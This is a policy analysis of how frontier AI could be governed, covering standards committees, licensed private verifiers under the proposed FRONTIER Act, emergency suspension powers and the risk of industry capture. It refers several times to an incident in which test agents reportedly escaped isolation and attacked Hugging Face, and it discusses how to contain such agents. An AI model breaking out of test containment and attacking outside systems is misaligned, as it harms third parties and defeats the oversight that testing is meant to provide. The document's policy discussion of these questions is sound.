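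The ruling helps less than it might with AI standards. According to the Commission, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The public therefore gains a right to read the text only after the main decisions have been made. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has usually spent a year or more on the draft. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but cannot force it to do so (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's proposal of 6 October would provide free access to standards developed under EU law and add transparency duties for the organisations, but Parliament and the member states still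 have to consider it, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) notes. Outside Europe, ISO/IEC 42001 still costs around 200 Swiss francs, while NIST's framework is free to download.

Engineers on a standards committee also make choices about values. A standard on bias in hiring software might limit how much less accurate a system can be for women than for men before its developer has to act. A committee of statisticians could set that limit at 2 percent or 5 percent and call it a technical tolerance, although the choice determines how many women lose a fair chance at a job. NIST faced the same problem with fairness. In the EU, Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its legal effect. This is a stronger check than Congress normally has over a NIST guideline, but it applies only after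 publication, and the Commission makes the final decision.

A standards committee is better than a government office at making people answer objections, but often worse at letting outsiders see who raised them. A legislature can summon an official who writes a bad guideline, but it will have trouble identifying the engineer who wrote a bad clause in a standard.

### Which questions to give to whom

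A frontier AI body should usually answer a question itself if the answer is likely to change before a standards committee could finish its work, and if each developer can act on the advice alone. For example, the right precautions for isolating agents during tests depend on what the latest agents can do, and one developer can adopt them without waiting for the others.

Consensus is better when a practice works only if many organisations do it the same way. A website cannot check an agent's identity if every developer uses a different method, and replacing a method that millions of websites have adopted would be very expensive. Website owners, browser makers and foreign governments all have a stake in which method is chosen, and a committee lets them object before it becomes too expensive to change.

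| Question | Who should answer it first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How should a developer isolate agents during tests? | The office | The answer may change within months |
| How should an agent prove its identity to a website? | A consensus body | Everyone has to use compatible methods |
| What should a model's documentation contain? | The office drafts it, a consensus body finishes it | Buyers need to compare models, but practice is still developing |
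| Which hacking tests show that a model is dangerous? | The office | The tests may contain working attacks |
| How quickly must a developer warn a victim of its agent? | The legislature, with technical advice | The choice is between the interests of the developer and those of the victim |

Some questions will move from one row to another. Once the office has twice revised its advice on isolating agents and changed little, the subject is probably stable enough for a committee, and the office can offer its text as a zero draft. If a committee already has a good draft that it expects to finish within a year, the office would do better to send its experts there than to publish a competing text. But it should keep a fallback ready, because JTC 21 also expected to finish on time and did not. If the office promises to wait for a committee without setting a date, developers may settle the question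 for themselves first.

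## Licensing private verifiers to apply the standards

A frontier AI body can license private companies to check developers, instead of writing detailed tests itself or waiting for a standards committee to do so. Legislators set a broad goal, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, and the companies work out whether each developer meets it. The FRONTIER Act calls these companies independent verification organisations (verifiers). The design appeals to people who distrust official guidance, because officials no longer write the tests. But under the Act's July text, a company hired by the developer would usually decide how safe a model must be.

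### Ball's voluntary bargain

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary system in which a private body authorised by the government would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits over injuries and losses) when customers misused its models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification.

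Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to break into and empty a small company's bank account. The company can't find the criminal, so it sues the developer. Ball's bargain would protect the developer against that claim. It would not protect a developer whose own systems caused the damage without any customer misuse, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Consumer protection and civil rights law would also still apply, although Ball would let legislators extend the bargain to harms such as algorithmic bias.

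Ball wants the government to authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he takes no position on which body's approach would be best. He also wants these bodies to oversee whole companies rather than individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and he points out that many computing thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most advanced.

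Developers would join only if they feared the lawsuits that joining protects them from. If courts rarely blame a developer for what its customers do, that protection is worth little, and careless developers would have the strongest reason to stay out because they would have to change the most. A legislature could make joining more attractive by expanding developers' liability, but a developer that faced ruinous lawsuits outside the system would hardly regard joining as voluntary.

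California legislators considered a similar bargain in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time, and would help developers holding their certificates defend against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Another 2025 bill, AB 1405, would regulate auditors more lightly, requiring them to enrol with a state agency that would publish their details and take complaints about misconduct. A hospital could use such a registry to find out who audited an AI system it wants to buy, while a licence would also show that officials had approved the auditor beforehand.

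### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo verification, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no protection from lawsuits in return. Trahan summarised a revised version on 19 November 2026 but had not released its full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The latest complete version was still the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, which provides for two kinds of outside review.

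| | Compliance audit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party, without a licence | A licensed verifier |
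| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

A developer whose framework didn't cover isolating test agents could leave them online and still pass the yearly audit, because it wouldn't have broken any promises, but a verifier could tell the developer that its framework was inadequate.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also requires yearly audits from 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace that law, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under the November revision, more protective state laws would survive. A developer might then need one audit for Illinois and another for the federal government, unless each accepted the other's report.

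### How verification would work

A company that wanted a licence would send the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests and measures, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and its method for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary could license the company only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

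The verifier would then judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. Most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses or value judgements. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will help cause $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million to halve the risk, because the definition compares total benefits with total risk and doesn't require further precautions that would be worth their cost.

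A second verifier might fail the same model because it gave much more weight to a small chance of an enormous disaster, or because it doubted the developer's forecast of the benefits, and both verifiers would be applying the statute. The Under Secretary could narrow the difference through the regulations the bill calls for on minimum requirements for assessments, but more detailed regulations would leave the verifiers less to decide.

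The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit and bars financial ties between the auditor and the developer, but for verification it leaves these matters to the Under Secretary's regulations on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent and whether there were enough of them.

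Verifiers would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security measures to protect its trade secrets, such as making the verifier read documents on the developer's premises. The verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. If the developer refused access altogether, the Justice Department could seek up to $1 million a day. The verifier could ask the department to act, although the developer would be its customer.

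The first assessments might begin more than eighteen months after the bill became law. The office would have 180 days to write regulations and would then have to license a verifier with room for a client, after which developers would have up to a year to hire one. If no applicant ever qualified for a license, developers would never have to hire a verifier.

### What happens after a bad report

Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's test agents can reach outside systems, and recommends cutting them off. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over the findings first. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on this. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.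 The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the developer promises to fix the problem in its next major release and the verifier considers that too late, the bill provides few ways to force an earlier fix. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to see whether anything has changed, and the Justice Department can seek penalties if the developer files late or misrepresents what it has done. But no clause clearly requires the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendation unless the weakness also violates the developer's own framework or the minimum requirements for frameworks. The licensing regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow the Under Secretary to require the fix, but the penalty clause for verification does not mention breaches of those regulations.

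At the other extreme, a verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A verifier might well consider the agents' internet access dangerous but be unable to call a catastrophe imminent. Fathom (2026) praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies close such gaps earlier.

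The obvious tool would be a corrective order requiring the developer to isolate its agents by a set date, with a penalty for each day it was late. Sponsors who want verification to change what developers do, and not only what they disclose, need to give the Under Secretary this power in the statute. They should also specify whether a verifier's adverse opinion is enough to justify an order or whether the office must first reach its own view.

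The bill is stricter with verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored it.

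This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for weaknesses, but it may also lead them to recommend everything they can think of, so that whatever later goes wrong is already on the list. A developer that received two hundred recommendations would have trouble telling which ones mattered. The threat is also distant, because catastrophes are rare. A lenient verifier could work for years before an accident exposed it, unless the Under Secretary regularly had someone repeat its assessments.

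Victims could do little to discipline verifiers either. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. A power company that lost a billion dollars' worth of equipment could not sue, even if the verifier's misconduct was wilful. The immunity is sensible because few companies would take on a small number of clients if one mistake could cost them billions. But it also gives official guidance more force. A verifier that had met its legal duties and followed the Under Secretary's "guidelines, or recommendations" could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Most verifiers would therefore follow them closely, and could judge developers by recommendations that the developers were free to ignore.

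### Whether private verifiers are more accountable

Supporters of licensing private verifiers have three good arguments. First, competing verifiers can try different methods. One might attack a copy of the developer's network with its own agents while another reads the full logs of the developer's agents from last month, and comparing the results would show which method finds more problems. Second, a verifier can revise its tests within days of learning about a new technique, whereas an office that had written the tests into a regulation would need another round of notice and comment. Third, no single official could impose a mistaken or politically convenient test on the whole industry.

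The last argument is weaker than it looks, because an Under Secretary who must approve every element of a plan has a lot of influence over the tests. Applicants would probably ask what officials wanted to see, as drug companies do with the FDA. Officials could then set standards through licensing decisions without publishing a guideline.

Those standards would also be harder for outsiders to examine than NIST's framework, which anyone can read and criticise. The regulations would go through notice and comment, but the July text does not require anyone to publish a verifier's plan or take comments on it. Each public report would describe the verifier's methods, but the developer could redact them where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or its safeguards. Reports and supporting material held by the office would be exempt from freedom of information requests. A researcher who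 suspected that a verifier's hacking test was too easy might never learn what the test was.

Part of the appeal of outside auditing is political. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that large developers and safety advocates both already support it. The two groups may have different systems in mind. Developers have good reason to like choosing their own verifier, but letting companies do so has caused the most trouble elsewhere.

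### The lesson of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are the closest precedent. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. US financial regulations relied on the ratings of a few agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had recognised, and the company selling the bond usually chose the agency and paid for the rating. The arrangement failed badly with mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The causes it named included flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, Moody's drive for market share and a lack of meaningful public oversight.

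More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bonds while a third agency, Fitch, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. Agencies that depended on repeat business had more to lose from a strict rating once their customers could switch to another agency.

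AI verifiers would be under even more pressure to please their clients. Perhaps five developers would be large enough to need a verifier, so one with two clients might lose half its income if either left. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could reject a weak plan or revoke a licence. The SEC had less control over rating agencies, because Congress barred it from regulating their methods when it expanded the SEC's powers in 2006. The Act's approach is an improvement, but it depends on officials noticing that a verifier has become lenient and being willing to close it down when there might be only two others.

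A more direct remedy is for the government to assign the verifier. After the financial crisis, the Senate voted to have a public board choose the agency for the first rating of complex securities, but the final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

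The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment alone achieved. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the risk of a catastrophe, which no instrument can measure. Still, the experiment suggests that a drafter should take the choice of verifier away from the developer and collect the fees centrally. The July text comes closest to this where it lets the Under Secretary require an extra assessment from "a licensed IVO" (the bill's abbreviation for a verifier), without saying that it must be the one the developer hired. An assessment by a rival verifier would be a useful check, but only if the office asked for it before something went wrong.

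### Constitutional limits on private power

Private verifiers also raise a constitutional question that an ordinary agency does not. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they governed. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices but a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court followed the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company calculated figures for a telecommunications fund but, the Court found, the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision.

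That final decision mattered in horse racing. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport. A federal appeals court found the scheme unconstitutional in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not properly change those rules, and Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks.

The role of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would probably survive a legal challenge under these cases, since they would give opinions and recommendations while officials kept control of licences and penalties. The legal risk would grow if Congress closed the enforcement gap by making a verifier's recommendations binding. A private company could then order a developer to change its safeguards, with no official responsible for the order. Corrective orders should therefore come from the Under Secretary, after an official has considered the verifier's report and the developer's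 reply. This would be slower, but voters and courts would know who had made the decision.

### Whether the government could do the testing itself

If only about five developers need a verifier, the government could examine those developers itself. An official who can tell whether a verifier's hacking test is good probably has the skill to run that test. Licensing would then require the government to hire scarce experts to supervise the verifiers' experts, and it would compete with the verifiers to hire them.

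Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours government testing. He argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill is in committee.

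Gottheimer's argument is strong for tests of weapons and hacking capabilities, because those tests may depend on classified knowledge of how an attack works. It is weaker for the rest of a verifier's job. To find out whether a developer's managers overrule its safety staff, a verifier has to read internal messages and interview people throughout the year, and a security clearance won't help much with that. A review before release would also miss the risks of models that a developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to assess those risks.

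The halt to CAISI's publishing in 2026 is also a reason not to rely on the government alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days, even if its findings embarrassed the White House. This protection is incomplete, because a verifier might fear losing its licence if it annoyed the administration. But an official who wanted to suppress a report would need legal grounds to revoke the licence, and the developer would still have to publish the report.

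It would probably be better to divide the work. Government staff would run the tests that need classified information, and verifiers would examine companies' daily practices. The office would assign each verifier to a developer and publish as much of its plan as security allowed. This would need a larger budget than CAISI has had, but if Congress won't pay for staff who can test five developers' models, the office probably couldn't recognise a bad verifier either.

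## Building in checks: consultation, review, expiry and emergency powers

An office that publishes guidance, assigns verifiers and fines developers needs checks of its own. A drafter can choose from at least nine, most of which come from older laws unrelated to AI. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a small, competent office.

| Check | A law or bill that uses it | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
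| Public comment on guidance | Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 | One to three months per document |
| Published reasons | Administrative Procedure Act, for binding rules | Days for short advice, months for a disputed rule |
| Balanced advisory membership | Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 | Months to set up, then weeks per meeting |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Federal criminal law on officials' finances | Slower hiring |
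| Reports to the legislature | H.R. 9363 | Staff time only |
| Legislative approval | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill | Months, or no change at all if nobody votes |
| Expiry date | H.R. 9363 | None until renewal |
| Court review | Administrative Procedure Act | None unless someone sues, then often a year or more |
| Outside audit | FRONTIER Act | Staff time only |

### Comments and reasons

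Federal law usually lets agencies issue guidance without taking comments, but Congress made an exception for the FDA. Since 1997 the FDA has had to let the public take part before it applies guidance on new or highly controversial subjects, unless it decides this is not feasible or appropriate. Comments can catch mistakes officials would miss. If a frontier AI body recommended cutting test agents off from the internet, a hospital could explain that it can't test its billing agent without a live connection to insurers.

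Public comments may also protect an office from the companies it deals with. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June proposal for "adaptive" federal institutions. It points out that an adaptive institution is also a discretionary one, "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it". Open consultation on the institution's binding requirements, Khan adds, helps prevent capture.

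Jason and Susan Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules. Agencies seemed to change their rules to suit businesses, but not other commenters. An office that expects developers' lawyers to write most of the comments it receives should therefore ask security researchers and hospitals directly for their views.

A comment period is a formality if officials have already decided, or if firms start following the draft before it is final. Some FDA drafts have stayed drafts for years while companies treated them as the agency's view. Legislation could make draft guidance lapse after six months unless the office finalizes it.

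Published reasons help outsiders spot a policy choice inside technical advice. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to explain the basis and purpose of binding rules, but not of most guidance. If an office says that a developer should warn people harmed by its AI agent within one day, its reasons should show how it weighed a faster warning against a more complete investigation. Offices can easily satisfy a duty to give reasons with boilerplate about having considered all views. That would be harder if the statute required them to state and answer the strongest objection they received.

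### Reports, votes and expiry dates

Congress would learn from the yearly report in H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI in statute, if the centre was short of engineers, but might not learn if the centre had reversed its advice on testing agents. A better report would list every document the centre had issued, changed or withdrawn. Congress could also use other sources. Lau and colleagues describe a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, though it will rely partly on its members' contacts in the industry.

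Reports change little if legislators ignore them, and a statute cannot do much to prevent that. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending any emergency in force. Congress ignored this requirement for decades, and presidents have kept renewing the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

Requiring a vote in Congress is a stronger check. Congress used to let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision without involving the President, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress can still require a new law before a decision takes effect. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Energy Department for testing.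 According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which the President would normally have to sign.

This is a reasonable way to decide which companies the law covers, but it would not work for containment advice that needs revising every few months. Britain has used a compromise for public health, where ministers can make urgent regulations immediately under a 1984 Act, but these lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even so, during the Covid pandemic Parliament sometimes debated regulations that ministers had already replaced.

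An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider the whole arrangement. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal regulation published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a scheme that would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would review each part before then. Nine years is long enough for an office to hire good people, but the five years in H.R. 9363 may not be.

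Renewal can also become routine. In 2006 Congress made permanent most of the temporary surveillance powers it had created in the Patriot Act five years earlier. Expiry also causes trouble if only one side of a bargain expires. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for setting no end date on its preemption of state law. If a federal office expired but the preemption did not, the states could not replace the office.

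An outside audit gives legislators a better account of the office's work than the office's own reports. But the GAO can only recommend changes, and an auditor without AI expertise may count the documents an office published on time without assessing whether the advice was good. To check the quality of the advice, a statute could have the auditor pick a few recommendations each year and pay independent engineers to test them.

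### Emergency powers

Most of these checks take weeks, which is too slow if a model is breaking into a hospital's computers. But an order to stop a model can cost its developer more than any fine, and officials must decide whether to issue one before they know much.

The government imposed export controls in June 2026 without a suitable statute. LawAI argues that, even if the decision was justified, the government had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. LawAI wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

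ARI's blueprint would let senior officials named in the statute stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model. They could also recall a model or order a specific precaution. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal. Under these rules, the government would have had to go to court by the Monday after it sent Anthropic the June letter. The actual controls lasted 18 days without a judge ruling on them.

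The Constitution may also require a prompt hearing. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats restrictions on releasing an open model as an administrative prior restraint, meaning an official ban on speech before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court to stop it. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models, but a statute that followed ARI's design would be easier to defend than one that left the developer to sue.

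Court review could still become a formality if judges accepted whatever officials told them in a classified hearing. A security-cleared lawyer who could challenge the evidence would help. The statute should also stop officials from issuing a new order on the same facts when the old one lapses.

ARI expects emergency orders to be rare because its proposed regulator would also set binding minimum standards for safety frameworks. Reviews could raise these standards but never let safety fall below the level already set. This would protect the standards from lobbying and from a change of president, but it could also preserve a mistake. For example, a ban on internet access for test agents might remain after engineers found that a monitored connection reveals dangerous behaviour earlier. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if the public was no less safe, but that would be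 hard to prove because the science of AI evaluation is still weak.

The blueprint would require developers' frameworks to include conditions for stopping work. ARI says that a dispute over whether a precaution is adequate should halt development or deployment until it is resolved, but sets no deadline for resolving it. By disputing a precaution, a regulator could therefore stop a developer for longer than the 72-hour limit on emergency orders allows, so these halts need a court deadline too.

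The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still asking experts for comments on the planned bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Like ARI, the sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections. The announcement does not explain what due process would involve, which will largely determine whether the emergency power is targeted. The bill should specify who can sign an emergency order, when it lapses and which court reviews it.

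Other proposals differ on whether a judge must approve a suspension first. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and would bar every other agency from doing so. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Because a judge can grant an urgent request within a day or so, the high threshold probably matters more than the need for a judge's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model without first asking a judge. The commentator amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, notes that the Act provides for administrative review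 and limits what courts can do about provisional orders, though it preserves constitutional claims.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give emergency powers to the Homeland Security Department. Developers would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and a developer that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), a reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

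Anthropic's threshold would probably exclude the attack as well, since there is no sign that the attack threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects well against political misuse, but legislators who want a power to stop escaped test agents should check that their threshold would cover such a case. They could set a lower threshold for a temporary order to disconnect agents from outside systems than for an order to withdraw a product.

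None of these proposals is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hinder the industry, so even the incoming Democratic Congress may need enough votes to override a veto.

### Industry capture

Officials can follow every procedure and still come to see AI as the companies do, and advisory boards are one way this happens. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's members to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. In 2024 the Homeland Security Department appointed 22 people to an AI safety board, including civil rights advocates, academics and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Even if civil rights advocates on such a board have an equal vote, they don't have the hundreds of engineers who can help a chief executive prepare for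 a meeting.

In May 2026, the White House discussed a similar arrangement for reviewing models, with a working group of executives and officials. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed with the companies under review could not be independent of them.

One alternative is to choose advisers who don't depend on the industry. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Authority would have a bipartisan advisory council of state attorneys general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Although the attorneys general would know how to enforce a law, they probably wouldn't know how to contain an AI agent. A mixed board could hear company engineers explain the technology, then have them leave before the members decide what to recommend.

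Rules for people who move between developers and government are harder to write, because an office needs these people. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them. Collin Burns, CAISI's director for four days in April, had been a researcher at Anthropic. If the law banned former employees of developers from working at CAISI, the office would find it much harder to recruit people who know how these companies train and test models.

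Existing federal law focuses on officials' finances and the individual cases they work on. Officials generally may not work on a matter that affects their own finances. The government can waive this rule, but the rule becomes a formality if waivers are routine. Most officials can solve the problem by selling their shares, but shares in a private AI company can be hard to sell. After leaving government, officials are permanently banned from representing others before it in specific cases they worked on, but the ban usually does not cover general policy. So the official who wrote the guidance on test agents could join a developer and help it respond to the same guidance.

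ARI would restrict moves between developers and the people who examine them, and would rotate examiners. Rotation stops friendships from making examinations more lenient, but a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems. Banning examiners from working for any large developer for two years after they leave would have a bigger drawback, because few young engineers would take a job that kept them from the obvious place to use their skills. A narrower rule would still let the office hire from the industry, but would bar officials from decisions about a former employer for two years and make them withdraw from a case as soon as they began job talks with the company involved.

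Higher pay would cost the office money, but it would help officials resist a developer's job offer without reducing the office's expertise. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale.

Congress could also separate the experts who advise from the officials who decide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* recommends that CAISI supply technical methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. People with industry experience could then advise without deciding whether to punish a former colleague's company. But CAISI's tests had little influence on the Mythos decision in June, which suggests that officials may ignore expert advice. Officials should have to publish their reasons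 when they reject it, with sensitive details removed.

### One incident, four routes

Suppose that, after the Hugging Face attack, a frontier AI body wants to contain agents during tests. It starts work on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The example assumes the body already has the staff and legal powers it needs, which no American body had at the time.

For the emergency order, we assume officials need three days to establish the facts. For the guidance, we assume three weeks to write a draft, 30 days for comments and three weeks to answer them. For the binding rule, we assume the body meets a 180-day deadline like those in the FRONTIER Act, then waits the 30 days that federal law usually requires before a rule takes effect. For the consensus standard, we assume ISO's members approve the project at the end of a 12-week vote and finish it on the fastest schedule,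 which is 18 months.

The last column also uses an assumed interval of 60 days between a leading developer's new frontier models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and was offering Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by early June, about two months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so the interval between releases across the industry was shorter.

| Route | Date | Days from 21 July 2026 | New models from one developer by then |
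|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 24 July 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| Guidance with comments | 1 October 2026 | 72 | 1 |
| Binding rule | 16 February 2027 | 210 | 3 |
| Consensus standard | 13 April 2028 | 632 | 10 |

The emergency order is by far the fastest, but under ARI's design it would lapse on 27 July unless the government went to court. It would also probably apply only to OpenAI, so other developers could keep their agents online.

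The guidance would reach every developer, and they could start using the draft on 11 August, but none of them would have to follow it. The rule would bind them, though 16 February is an optimistic date for it. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still has not settled which incidents companies must report. An agency can sometimes skip the comment period for good cause and issue an interim rule within weeks, although developers could challenge its reasons in court.

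Ten new models would be released before the consensus standard was published, and developers usually test a model before releasing it. The standard would therefore describe agents several generations old. That may be acceptable for the basic design of an isolated test network, but probably not for a list of the ways agents escape one.

Developers may slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If the interval between models doubled to 120 days, the guidance would be ready before the next model was released, the binding rule after one new model and the standard after five.

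The body should start several routes at once. It could order OpenAI to disconnect its agents, publish one draft as both immediate guidance and a proposed rule, and collect a single set of comments. The guidance should expire when the rule takes effect, or on a fixed date if the body never adopts the rule. Once the rule has worked for a year or so, the body could offer the rule's text to a standards committee.

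### Questions for judging a body

An outsider can learn a good deal about an existing body without seeing its confidential work. These questions are a place to start:

1. Does the body publish all its guidance in one place, with dates and earlier versions? If not, a firm may not know which advice is current.
2. What happens to a firm that refuses to follow a recommendation? The answer may be in a procurement rule or another state's law, so the body's own penalties are not enough to go on.
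3. Who objected to its last important document, and did the final version answer them? A summary that thanks everyone for their input is a bad sign.
4. Has it ever withdrawn or reversed its advice? A body that never does so in such a young field is probably not checking whether its advice works.
5. When did it last publish a finding that embarrassed a large developer or its own government?
6. Where did its senior staff work before, and where did the last few to leave go? Moves to developers are normal, but the body should be able to show which decisions those people stayed out of.
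7. Could it repeat a developer's safety test with its own staff and computers? If it could not, it has to trust the developer's results.
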